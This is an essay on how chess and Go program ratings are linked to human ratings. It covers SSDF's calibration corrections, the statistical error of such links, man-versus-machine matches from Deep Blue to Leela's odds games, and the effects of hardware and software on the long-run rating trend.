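Once a program plays better than the engine judging its moves, only games can show how it compares with people. Putting human and program ratings on one scale (linking) then depends on how many games people and programs have played against each other, and under what conditions. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose ratings Our World in Data and AI Impacts use, has the longest record of trying to link human and program ratings.

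### How the Swedish list got its level

SSDF started its rating list in 1984. Its members ran the games at home at 40 moves in two hours, usually in 20-game matches between two programs, and had run more than 40,000 games by the end of 1994. SSDF used Elo's formula to calculate each program's rating from its score and its opponents' average rating.

Games between programs determine only the differences between their ratings. To set the overall level, SSDF used several hundred games that programs had played against Swedish players in serious tournaments. If some programs averaged 1800 on a provisional list and scored 50% against players who averaged 1900, SSDF would add 100 points to the ratings of all programs, including those that had never played a person.

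SSDF lowered this level again and again, as Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records:

| Year | Points taken off every program |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49 |
| 1985 or 1986 | 23 |
| 1986 | 17–22 |
| 1987 | about 3 |
| 1988 | about 18 |
| 1989 | about 70 |
| 2000 | 100 |

The reductions total about 280 points. If each correction had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all seven going in the same direction would be 1 in 64, so the list probably had a persistent upward bias.

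Thoralf Karlsson, SSDF's chairman, described one source of bias in an August 2000 statement quoted by Sonas (2003) in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*. SSDF had sometimes discarded older games because it believed people had since learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses. Games against unprepared opponents made the programs look stronger, so dropping them lowered the ratings on SSDF's list.

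The level then stayed the same from the summer of 1991 until 2000. It was based on 337 games from 1987 to 1991, and SSDF had not managed to arrange any more. By 2000 the best programs were obviously doing worse against people than their ratings implied. Karlsson compared the list with recent games against Elo-rated players, found it about 100 points too high and lowered it.

This correction had weaknesses too. According to Sonas, it used about 100 games from 1997 to 2000, against people whose average rating was below 2400. Only two events included very strong players, and the programs there ran on different hardware from SSDF's, so Karlsson had to estimate the effect of the difference.

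Karlsson did not know why the list's ratings had been too high. Besides human learning, he mentioned that Swedish ratings might differ from Elo ratings elsewhere, and that a list built from games between computers might exaggerate the rating differences between programs.

In its answers to common questions, written around 1995, SSDF warned that US ratings were about 150 points higher than Swedish ones, with the gap perhaps larger below 2000 and smaller above. A program rated 1900 in Sweden would therefore be rated around 2050 in the United States, so a chart that marks "expert level" has to specify which country's ratings define it.

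Like FIDE's 2024 correction, a change of level leaves a break in any chart that uses the lists as published. In 1995 SSDF rated the program Genius 3.0 at 2440 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On the level used since August 2000, the same program on the same computer has a rating of about 2340.

### The chance error of a link

How precisely a set of games links two pools depends on the score as well as the number of games. Let $p$ be a machine's expected score against a group of people. The Elo formula turns it into a rating gap

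$$D = 400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} = 173.7\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. A small error in the score changes the gap by that error times

$$\frac{dD}{dp} = \frac{173.7}{p(1-p)}$$

If there are no draws, the score from $n$ games has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the link:

$$\text{SE}(D) \approx \frac{173.7}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

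The error is smallest when the two sides are equal.

| Machine's score | Rating gap | Standard error after 100 games | Games needed for an error of 35 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 35 | 100 |
| 75% | 191 | 40 | about 130 |
| 91% | 400 | 60 | about 300 |
| 95% | 512 | 80 | about 530 |
| 99% | 798 | 175 | about 2,500 |

At 99% even these figures are optimistic, because a machine that wins 99 games in 100 on average has a 37% chance of winning all of its first 100, and the formula then gives no finite gap. Draws make a link more precise. If half the games in an even match are drawn, the error after 100 games falls from 35 points to about 25.

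SSDF followed a similar rule of thumb, regarding matches between programs more than 400 points apart as meaningless. By the formula, a 20-game match has a standard error of 78 points between equals and 135 points across a 400-point gap, so the lopsided match still yields about a third as much information. Its result may also be biased, and playing more games would not fix that. In *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?*, the programmer and statistician Chrilly Donninger (2003) explains that the normal distribution often used for Elo ratings underestimates the weaker player's chances when the gap is wide.

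Sonas and Donninger disagreed about the size of the chance error in the result of Donninger's own program, Brutus, which scored 9 out of 11 against opponents rated just under 2500 on average at a tournament in Lippstadt in August 2003. In *Computers vs computers and humans*, Sonas (2003) calculated a performance rating of about 2765, the rating at which a player would be expected to get that score. He called eleven games "a pretty good sample" and moved Brutus up to second place among programs. Donninger replied that eleven games could not separate the top programs, and that even 1,000 games leave an uncertainty of about 10 points. The standard errors given by the formula support Donninger's view, at 136 points for Brutus's result and 11 for an even match of 1,000 games.

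The formula gives an error of at least 19 points for the 337 older games in SSDF's calibration and 35 for the 100 newer ones, or about 40 for the difference between them. The 100-point correction in 2000 therefore probably reflected more than chance, though uncertainty about hardware and opponents adds to this error.

Researchers have to link machine ratings to human ratings while people and machines are close in strength, and in chess that period was short. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game, which shows only that he was probably more than 400 points stronger. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. Most of the useful evidence comes from the twenty years in between, and playing more games on equal terms now can't add to it.

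### When the scale needs stretching

SSDF corrected its list by subtracting the same number from every program, which assumes that a 100-point gap between two programs is also worth 100 points against people. If it isn't, the link needs a slope as well as a shift:

$$R_{\text{human scale}} = a + b\,R_{\text{machine list}}$$

If $b$ is 1, the machine and human ratings differ only by a constant. If $b$ is 0.7, a program that gains 100 points on the machine list gains only 70 against people.

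The slope is probably below 1. Sonas points out that a program that searches 17 moves deep has a large advantage over one that searches 15 or 16, because it searches everything the other does and more. People don't look nearly that far ahead, so the extra depth matters less against them. Developers can also prepare a new program's openings against older programs, which anyone can buy and test. Sonas estimated that better hardware added 40 points a year to the top of SSDF's list and better software another 30, and he doubted that either gain carried over fully to games against people.

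The top programs' performance ratings against people averaged 2444 in 1995–97 and 2647 in 1998–2000, then rose by only 62 points in 2001–03. On SSDF's list, the best programs of 2003 were about 200 points ahead of those of three years before, so the slope was about 0.3 points against people per point on the list. In the period before that, ratings against people rose roughly as fast as ratings on the list. The slope fell from about 1 to 0.3 within a few years, so it is too unstable to extrapolate. Part of the change may be chance, and part may come from a different mix of opponents. SSDF had also recalibrated with games from 1997 to 2000, when the programs were doing unusually well.

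The results also depended on how strong the human opponents were. In 2003 the program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina. In one, its opponents' average rating was 2445, which gave it a performance rating of about 2740. In the other, both figures were 120 points lower. Sonas found that programs typically did worse than expected against people rated more than 100 points below them, and better than expected against players rated 2600 or higher. Donninger thought this happened because the rating formula fits poorly at wide rating gaps, and that Shredder had simply met weaker opponents. If he is right, FIDE's own ratings have the same problem, since favourites there also score less than predicted.

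SSDF noticed a related effect in its own list, which seemed to be "squeezed" as programs played more games, with the top and bottom programs moving closer together. SSDF suspected a flaw in Elo's system, but regression to the mean would explain at least part of the effect, because the highest-rated programs, like FIDE's favourites, are more likely to be overrated until further games correct the error. In early 1994 SSDF found that 14 of 28 programs it checked had lost points, most of them highly rated. It attributed this to chance, but regression would produce the same pattern. Each program at the top of a new list has played fewer games than the older ones, so a curve through the yearly leaders runs slightly high.

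Estimating a slope takes far more data than estimating a shift. Suppose two programs, rated 2000 and 2300 on a machine list, each play 100 games against people of about their own strength. Each program's estimated human rating has a standard error of 35 points, so the difference between the two ratings has a standard error of 49, and the slope has one of 49/300, or 0.16. A true slope of 0.8 would be hard to tell from 1. Even if the relationship is a straight line, extending it to a program rated 3000 on the list gives an estimated human rating with a standard error of about 140 points.

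### Opponents who know how to play machines

A person's rating reflects results against other people, and some people do much better or worse against programs. Sonas (2003), in *How (not) to play chess against computers*, compared 30 leading players and found that this difference was linked to playing style. Against similarly rated opponents, most grandmasters make a sacrifice that leads to a win in about 10% or 11% of their games. Yasser Seirawan, John van der Wiel and Joel Benjamin did this in 7% to 9% of their games, and all three did considerably better against computers than their ratings suggested. Kasparov, Judit Polgar and Alexander Shabalov sacrificed at least twice as often as those three, and played at least 200 points below their ratings against computers.

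Tournament results are consistent with this. Van der Wiel won the Aegon tournament, an annual event between people and computers in The Hague, in 1991 and 1995, and Seirawan won it in 1996. Benjamin was the top scorer at three consecutive Harvard Cups, which also matched people against computers. These results are not independent evidence, because Sonas probably counted many of the same games.

Players who specialize in beating computers bias the link between machine and human ratings. If everyone who plays the programs performs 100 points better against them than against people, the programs will be rated 100 points too low for the average opponent. The early Aegon tournaments had many such specialists, yet SSDF cited the event as reassurance that the level of its ratings was about right.

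Preparation can change a player's level as much as style does. In October 1989 Kasparov beat Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, 2–0. Hsu and Campbell, two of Deep Blue's designers, put the rating gap at roughly 350 points but thought Kasparov might have been playing another 200 points higher because he had studied all the computer's games. The formula predicts 1.76 points out of 2 for a 350-point lead and 1.92 for a 550-point lead, so a 2–0 score is consistent with either. By Sonas's figure, however, Kasparov lost at least 200 points against computers over his career. If Kasparov is the bridging player, a machine's rating would differ by 400 points depending on which adjustment applies.

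Programmers can also prepare for human opponents. Sonas mentions Gambit Tiger, a version of Chess Tiger configured to do better against people, and X3D Fritz, supposedly tuned to beat Kasparov. Such tuning raises a program's rating in the human pool without necessarily improving its moves. The higher rating reflects a real gain in results against people, but that gain doesn't carry over to the machine list.

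The link between machine and human ratings also depends on whether the games come from tournaments or matches. Sonas found that computers scored progressively better as a one-on-one match went on, probably because people tire, but found no such pattern in tournaments with many players.

### From Deep Blue to Deep Fritz

The best-known links between machine and human ratings at the top of the human scale are a few matches against champions. The table gives each machine's score and the rating lead over its opponents that the formula implies. The error estimates do not account for draws.

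| Match | Machine's score | Implied lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v Kasparov, 1996 | 2–4 | −120 | 150 |
| Deep Blue v Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ | 58 | 144 |
| Deep Fritz v Kramnik, 2002 | 4–4 | 0 | 123 |
| Deep Junior v Kasparov, early 2003 | 3–3 | 0 | 142 |
| X3D Fritz v Kasparov, November 2003 | 2–2 | 0 | 174 |
| Three programs v three grandmasters, Bilbao 2004 | 8½–3½ | 154 | 110 |
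| Hydra v Adams, 2005 | 5½–½ | 417 | 257 |
| Three programs v three former FIDE champions, Bilbao 2005 | 8–4 | 120 | 106 |
| Deep Fritz v Kramnik, 2006 | 4–2 | 120 | 150 |

A single match is weak evidence of how a machine's rating compares with a human's. Before the 1997 match, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Four points corresponds to a rating lead of 120 points. His actual result was about 180 rating points lower, a little over one standard error, so it would not have been surprising even if the experts had been right.

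The matches were played under different conditions, which favoured one side or the other. In 1997 Kasparov could not see Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his and was allowed to change the program between games. IBM then dismantled the machine, so there were no further games from which to estimate its strength. In 2002 Kramnik had a copy of Deep Fritz to practise with for months, and its developers had frozen the code. If a game went past 56 moves, he could adjourn it overnight and analyse the position with the program. In 2006 he again received a copy in advance, though the version he played had an updated opening book. During the opening he could see the book moves on the program's display.

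The comparison also depended on the time limit. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, 5–3 over eight games. It won the four blitz games 3–1 and the two 15-minute games 1½–½, but Anand won the two games at normal tournament speed 1½–½. A rating based on the blitz games would have put the program far above him, while one based on the slow games would have put it far below.

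The three matches from 2002 and 2003 were all tied, so the machines scored 9 out of 18. In the four events from 2004 to 2006 they scored 26 out of 36, which implies a rating lead of about 166 points with a standard error of 65. This lead is only an average across different programs and opponents.

Experts disagreed in the period between the two groups of matches. In *Man vs Machine*, Sonas (2003) noted that computers and players rated 2700 or more had tied seven events in a row over five years, and concluded that computers would not inevitably overtake the best humans. SSDF's list had just produced its first rating above 2800, and he thought such ratings exaggerated the programs' chances. In Bilbao in October 2004, the machines beat a human team with an average rating of about 2680 by 8½–3½, a performance of about 2835. The top program on SSDF's list at the end of that year was rated 2800.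 The two figures agree well, although the Bilbao figure could easily be off by 100 points and Hydra ran on 16 processors. Fritz ran on an ordinary notebook computer and scored 3½ out of 4, the same as Hydra. By August 2005, IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) was describing Bilbao as the turning point.

After Kramnik's defeat in 2006, humans and programs played no more major matches on equal terms. Programs kept gaining points on machine lists, including a jump when SSDF changed its hardware in 2008, but those gains were no longer checked directly against human players.

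### AlphaGo's ladder

In Go, the best programs and professionals were closely matched for months rather than decades. DeepMind measured AlphaGo's strength by having its versions play each other and other programs, and fixed the scale with one human, the European champion Fan Hui, who was rated 2908. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster, informal ones. The version that played him was rated about 3140, roughly 230 points above him, which gives an expected score of 79%. It scored 80% over the ten games, and the link formula gives the rating gap implied by that score a standard error of 137 points.

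The next human reference was Lee Sedol's 4–1 loss to AlphaGo in March 2016. The version that beat him was rated 3739. The later AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were rated 4858 and 5185, based mostly on games between programs.

AlphaGo Zero's developers included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee in its ratings because games between versions of the same program would otherwise have made the ratings unrealistically high. New versions train on games against older ones and can learn their particular weaknesses, which is the same slope problem that SSDF had with openings. But the two matches contain only fifteen games. Even if all the games measured the same gap, their combined standard error would be about 112 points, and neither match measures the slope above 3739.

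Later results against people provide little evidence about the slope above 3739. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, which makes a lead of less than about 500 points unlikely but sets no upper limit. If the true slope were 0.7, Master's rating on the human scale would be 4522 instead of 4858. It would still have about a one in five chance of winning all 60 games against an opponent rated 3900, higher than any human has reached, and a better chance against the weaker players it actually faced.

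The top of the ladder has the same weakness. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100–0. A lead of about 600 points could produce that result, but the published ratings put them 1,446 points apart. The rest of the gap depends on programs of intermediate strength, each of which beat its predecessors by a measurable margin. These intermediate links may be quite accurate for games between programs. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5185 is a good guide to its results against AlphaGo Master, which it beat 89–11, but it can't tell us much about how a professional would do against it, beyond the near certainty of losing.

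### Giving a grandmaster a piece

A handicap can make games against humans close again. If a machine starts without one of its pieces and scores about 50% against grandmasters, 100 games link its rating to theirs with an error of only 35 points. That rating applies to the machine with its handicap, so a further step is needed to estimate how many rating points the handicap removes.

Engines used to lose to grandmasters at knight odds, in which the machine begins without a knight. In 2020 David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 at these odds. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on a neural network, has since changed this with networks trained to play with fewer pieces. In 2024 it won 14 of 18 games against Aleksandr Lenderman, drawing 2 and losing 2, at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

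The time limit has a large effect. Leela's match with the grandmaster Awonder Liang in December 2024 was first to six wins and began at ten minutes plus five seconds per move (Kaufman, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*). Liang lost with one win, seven draws and six losses (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). He won one and drew three of the four slower games, and all six losses came in the ten games at three minutes plus two seconds.

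Matches at larger handicaps have also become competitive. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost blitz matches to Leela 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds, and drew a match of even faster games at queen odds. In 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909.

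The most careful test at a slow time limit took place in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games at rook odds in which the human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and could win prize money, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against a field that averaged 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds programs, concluded that at this pace an international master of about 2400 would break even at rook odds and a strong grandmaster of about 2600 at knight odds. The knight-odds estimate is much less certain because it rests partly on a single win over an international master.

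In March 2026 Leela offered a prize to the first titled player who could beat it over 30 blitz games when it gave up its queen for a knight. It scored more than 86% over the first 300 games, mostly at three minutes a side. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won 20–14. Leela played more than 400 games against masters and grandmasters at the slower limit, and nobody else managed an even score.

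The program's rating depends heavily on the choice of human scale. For the games at the slower limit, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives a performance rating of about 2614 based on FIDE's classical ratings, 2582 on its blitz ratings, 2860 on Lichess ratings and 3036 on Chess.com ratings, a range of 454 points. Practice against the program also affects the results. Most players had gained experience at the faster limit before they played the slower games, and Xiong said that his many bullet games against the queen-odds program had helped.

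To see how precisely handicaps could reconnect the two pools, one can try the second step with Kaufman's figures. He counts a knight as 3 units and a rook as 4, where a unit is the value of removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop. His break-even ratings of 2600 and 2400 therefore imply 200 rating points per unit. Nakamura's matches agree, since his two scores imply a difference of 208 points between knight and rook odds, though with an error of about 165. If the value of a unit stayed the same down to no handicap at all, Leela would break even with a player rated

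$$2600 + 3 \times 200 = 3200$$

This is a long extrapolation, so if each of the two break-even ratings has a standard error of 50 points, the result has a standard error of 250. Leela also topped SSDF's final list, in 2023, with a rating of 3586, though on other hardware and with a different network. The 386-point difference between that rating and the extrapolated one would be expected if the machine list were stretched, but it is only about one and a half standard errors, too little to show that the list is stretched.

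Better data could shrink that error. Matches at one-pawn and two-pawn odds would shorten the extrapolation, and having the same people play at each handicap, as Nakamura did, would cancel out errors in their ratings. However, a pawn's value may not be constant, since it depends on the strength of both sides. A beginner often fails to use an extra knight, while a strong engine with one beats another engine almost every time. Games between engines therefore cannot supply the missing conversion either, because the link formula breaks down at scores close to 100%.

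The Jerusalem results also suggest that Leela's rating depends on the strength of its opponents. It scored 68% against the stronger players for a performance rating of 2417, which means they averaged about 2290. It scored 75% against the remaining players, who by subtraction averaged about 2020. A player with a constant strength of 2321 should have scored about 55% against the first group and 85% against the second. Kaufman's explanation is that Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to break even at the handicap, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly, and weaker players accept. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23 and probably underrated, which may also have lowered Leela's score against them.

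The hardest problem is that the program giving odds is a different player from the one on the machine lists. Leela's networks for odds games learn to keep positions complicated and to set problems for a weaker opponent, which may be the wrong way to play an equal one. Kaufman expects the odds programs to improve much faster than is possible in standard chess. If they do, a grandmaster will need a higher rating each year to hold his own at knight odds, even if the strongest engines don't improve. A handicap link is therefore most useful with a fixed program, which can be an old one. People could play a program from the early 2000s that is close to their own level, and that program could play successively stronger ones up to the present, with each step small enough to measure. The human end of this chain would be sound, but the steps between programs would still need a slope that games against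 people can't check.

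## Drawing the chess trend line across seventy years

No single list covers computer chess from the 1950s to the present. Published curves usually combine rough estimates for the early programs with the ratings that SSDF issued from 1984 until it closed its list at the end of 2023. The curve can bend where two sources meet or where a list changed its methods or computers, and these bends look like faster or slower progress. Analysts can correct these errors more easily than drift in human ratings, because the old programs still exist and can play again.

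### Estimates before 1984

AI Impacts starts its curve in 1957 with the Bernstein program, apparently the first that could play a complete game of chess. The program's rating of about 800 comes from an unsourced diagram in Hans Moravec's book *Robot*. A chart by L. Stephen Coles in the magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, also unsourced, shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950. AI Impacts chose Moravec's figure partly because it seemed more reliable and partly to err towards a narrow human range.

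In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey of how quickly software improves, Grace (2013) found that chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades. Coles had calculated about 40 points a year from his own chart.

Joining the early estimates to SSDF's list produces a drop of about 370 points. Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at around 2000, but the Novag Super Constellation, which led SSDF's list at the end of 1984, had only 1631. SSDF tested computers that people could buy for their homes, while the strongest programs of 1980 ran on much larger or specially built machines, so the drop does not mean that programs got worse.

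Part of the step may come from the difference between American and Swedish ratings, since many early estimates probably used the American scale. The size of that difference is uncertain. Pribut (1995), in *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ*, advised readers to add 180 points to SSDF's figures to get an American rating. Laight (1999), in the forum discussion *Chess Tiger*, quotes a version of SSDF's FAQ that gives the difference as about 50 points.

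A curve that ignores the change in computers shows progress speeding up in the 1980s. It rises 31 points a year from the Bernstein program's 800 in 1957 to 1631 in 1984, then 58 points a year to 2902 in 2006. The strongest machines of any size improved much more steadily, gaining 52 points a year from 800 in 1957 to about 2000 in 1980. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) places Deep Blue, a little arbitrarily, at 2900 in 1997. If that rating is right, the strongest machines gained 53 points a year from 1980 to 1997.

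It is therefore better to draw two lines, one for the strongest machine of any kind and one for home computers. Home computers reached a rating of 2000 in about 1989 and 2900 in 2006, each time nine years after the largest machines. These figures are rough, especially Deep Blue's, but a steady gap of about nine years is more believable than a sudden acceleration in the year SSDF began its list.

### The leaders of SSDF's list

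For the later years, Grace and AI Impacts both used a table of the programs that led SSDF's list at the end of each year. These are some of its entries:

| Year | Leading program | Computer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502, 4 MHz | 1631 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030, 36 MHz | 2138 |
| 1996 | Rebel 8.0 | Pentium, 90 MHz | 2337 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | Pentium, 200 MHz | 2418 |
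| 1999 | Chess Tiger 12.0 | K6-2, 450 MHz | 2594 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2709 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2808 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2902 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | Q6600, four cores | 3238 |
| 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | Q6600, four cores | 3221 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | Ryzen 1800X, eight cores | 3406 |
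| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | Ryzen 1800X, eight cores | 3573 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero 0.26.3 | 3060 Ti graphics card | 3586 |

SSDF lowered every program's rating by 100 points in 2000. Copies of the original lists show that the compilers adjusted the series for earlier years to match, so it has no break at that date. Pribut reprints the list of April 1995, and Rebel, a company that sold chess software, reprinted the top of the list of 26 November 1999.

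| Program | Rating on the original list | Rating in the year-end series | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mephisto Amsterdam | 1926 (1995 list) | 1827 (for 1985) | 99 |
| Mephisto Vancouver 68030 | 2234 (1995 list) | 2127 (for 1991) | 107 |
| Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 2342 (1995 list) | 2235 (for 1993) | 107 |
| Chess Tiger 12.0 | 2696 (1999 list) | 2594 (for 1999) | 102 |

The differences of a few points from 100 presumably come from games that SSDF played later. The series also seems to allow for the smaller cuts of the 1980s. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, SSDF took about 110 points off the list between 1986 and 1989, yet the series' 1985 rating for the Mephisto Amsterdam is almost exactly 100 points below the program's 1995 rating. The compilers probably took the old programs' ratings from a list from after August 2000.

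Copying each year's figure from that year's list would give 2696 for 1999 and 2607 for 2000. The curve would then show a loss of 89 points in a year when the leader's rating rose by 13.

Our World in Data also joins two sources, taking its figures before 2020 from the Chess.com video and later ones from archived copies of SSDF's list. The two parts should fit together if the video used the corrected level. A quick test is whether the 1999 value is near 2594 rather than 2696.

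The last point of the curve is also doubtful. According to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), Leela Chess Zero 0.29.0 entered at 3610 and became the first program above 3600. The year-end series instead has version 0.26.3 in first place for 2023, at 3586. Version 0.29.0 had played only 297 games in May, so its rating may have fallen later, or the compilers may have missed it.

SSDF has closed its list, so anyone extending the curve past 2023 must attach another one. The safest way is to find programs that appear on both lists, on similar computers and at similar time limits, and shift the new list by their average difference. The overlap should include both weak and strong programs to show whether the difference grows with rating, which would mean that one list is stretched compared with the other.

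### When every program moves at once

The largest rise in the year-end series is from 2007 to 2008, when the leader's rating went from 2935 to 3238. SSDF had just replaced its test computers. The new ones had twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and ran a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. According to Grace, the average program gained 120 points from the change.

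Deep Rybka 3 took the lead from Rybka 2.3.1 on the same list. If it gained the average 120 points from the change of computer, the other 183 came from better software. Two other groups that test programs against one another, the Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL) and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), recorded big jumps at about the same time without changing their computers, which supports a large improvement in the program.

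CEGT's curve breaks in the opposite direction, with the ratings of its top engines all dropping by around 200 points at the start of 2012. Grace points out that this cannot be a real decline, because the software of 2011 was still available in 2012. The most likely cause is a change in how CEGT calculated its ratings. Anyone joining CEGT's ratings up to 2011 to another list from 2012 would have to account for the drop, or it would appear as a gap between the lists.

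CCRL's curve also has jumps near its end, and Graham Banks, who worked on the list, told Grace that they most likely came from experiments with the rating method. In all these cases, the best test is to follow individual programs. A stored program's strength doesn't change on the same computer, so if all the old programs on a list gain or lose the same amount in one month, the scale or the computers have changed. If one new program moves ahead while the other ratings stay the same, it is probably stronger.

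Deep Rybka 3 led SSDF's list at the end of 2008, 2009 and 2010, but its rating fell from 3238 to 3232 to 3227 even though the program and its computer were the same. The decline is small enough to be chance or regression to the mean. It makes no sense on a chart of the best available program, since the older version could still play.

SSDF's hardware upgrades affect the curve more than the 2008 case alone suggests. *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) lists six generations of test computer, from the 90 MHz Pentium to the Ryzen 1800X. Between the end of 1995 and the end of 2021, the leader's rating rose by 1,272 points. Of these, 660 came in the five years when the leader first ran on a new generation (1997, 1999, 2001, 2008 and 2017), an average of 132 points a year, compared with 29 a year in the other 21 years.

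Hardware did not necessarily produce all 660 points, because the leading program usually changed in the same years. The dates of the steps, however, depend on when SSDF bought computers. The home computers on sale got faster every year, while SSDF's fastest machine remained the 1200 MHz Athlon from 2001 until 2008. A smoother curve would spread the 120 points of 2008 over those seven years, at about 17 points a year.

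### Running old programs again

An old chess program can still play a new one, whereas Capablanca can never play Carlsen. Matches between programs also make it possible to separate causes of improvement that are hard to separate in people. Playing two programs against each other on the same computer shows the effect of software, and playing one program against itself on two different computers shows the effect of hardware.

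SSDF's lists contain many such pairs because SSDF rated each combination of program and computer as a separate player. On the April 1995 list, three programs ran on both a 90 MHz Pentium and a 486 at 50 to 66 MHz. The Pentium rating was higher by 71 points for Genius 3.0, 64 for MChess Pro 4.0 and 73 for Hiarcs 3.0. In May 2023, Arasan 23.4 was rated 3524 on the eight-core Ryzen and 3439 on the older four-core computer, a gap of 85 points.

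Karlsson (2002), in *Fritz tops the computer lists again*, reported that several programs had gained 50 to 100 points in almost three years on the same 450 MHz machine, so software added about 17 to 35 points a year. Over roughly the same period, from the end of 1999 to the end of 2002, the top rating on the whole list rose 55 points a year. Software therefore produced between a third and two-thirds of the rise, which agrees with Grace's estimate that hardware contributed about half.

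Grace's own comparison covers a longer period. On equal hardware, CCRL rated Rybka 4.1 about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. Nearly all the progress after 2006 seems to have come in one jump, with Rybka 3, so the rate of improvement may not apply to other periods.

Older estimates attributed much more of the improvement to hardware. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had versions of it with different search depths play one another. Each extra level of search was worth about 200 points for ratings between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. According to the computer chess writers David Levy and Monty Newborn, a program needs about six times the speed to search one level deeper, which makes the gain about 77 points per doubling of speed. They also argued that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained 200 points for each level that faster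 hardware added. Grace objects that this would mean better software contributed nothing, and that by then programs were already in the range where Thompson had found smaller gains.

The value of a doubling depends on the program, the kind of hardware and how fast the computer already is:

| Test | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|
| Belle in the 1970s, between 1400 and 2000 | about 77 |
| Two programs on a 486 at 33 MHz and at 50 to 66 MHz, 1995 (not quite a doubling) | 37 and 40 |
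| Rybka versions, doubling the number of processors | 30 to 60 |
| Rule of thumb on chess forums, doubling speed | 60 to 70 |
| Stockfish 8, searching over a million positions a move | 14 to 35 |
| Stockfish 8, searching fewer than 35,000 positions a move | 201 to 335 |

The Stockfish figures come from Hippke, who measured how much a modern engine weakens as it gets less computing power. CCRL rated Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016, at 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor at 40 moves in 15 minutes, which let it examine about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke had the engine play a copy of itself with half as much time, then had that copy play another with half the time of the first copy, and so on for twelve halvings.

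| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 24 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 76 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 131 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 271 |

The first step, a loss of 14 points, is based on only 100 games. Even if half of those games were draws, the standard error would be about 25 points, so the true loss might be zero or 50. Hippke used 1,000 games per step in the lower half of the ladder, where the losses are much larger. Like AlphaGo's ladder, this one relies on games between versions of the same program, so it probably exaggerates how much weaker the slow copy would be against people.

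Engines differ in how quickly the gain from each doubling of search shrinks. In an experiment with Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, the gain per doubling fell below 70 points at around four million positions per move, compared with about one million for Stockfish 8. So no single number of points per doubling can adjust all old ratings for modern hardware.

Hippke matched the speeds to the home computers of each year and concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a computer from 1997. The home programs of the time did not reach that level until about 2006. Hippke calls this gap a hardware overhang, meaning that the computers were fast enough years before the programs were good enough. In an earlier version of the experiment, he had estimated that a 100 MHz 486 from 1994 would have been enough.

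Hippke's benchmarks support an even earlier date. On his ladder, Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 positions per move to reach 2851. A 33 MHz 386 from 1989 examines about 1,000 positions a second, so it would need 83 seconds a move, less than half the three minutes available at 40 moves in two hours. The 1997 date appears to be based on only a few seconds a move. Hippke warns that the speeds he assigns to years before 2000 can be wrong by a factor of a few, that old computers had little memory and that Stockfish had to be adapted to run on them. Even at half the benchmark speed, the 386 would finish each move within three minutes.

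SSDF ran a similar test with a real machine. In 2023 it rated a small dedicated chess computer that ran Komodo 12.1 on two 1 GHz processor cores of a kind used in phones. After its first 100 games, the computer was rated 3177, more than 200 points above the best home computer of 2007.

The reverse question is how much computing power an old program would need to match a new one. Hippke left it for a later post, but Grace's figures allow a rough answer. Rybka 1.1 was about 200 points weaker than Rybka 4.1 on the same computer. It would need about ten times the computing power to catch up if each doubling added 60 points, or about 100 times if each added 30. It would need even more if the gains shrink as speed rises.

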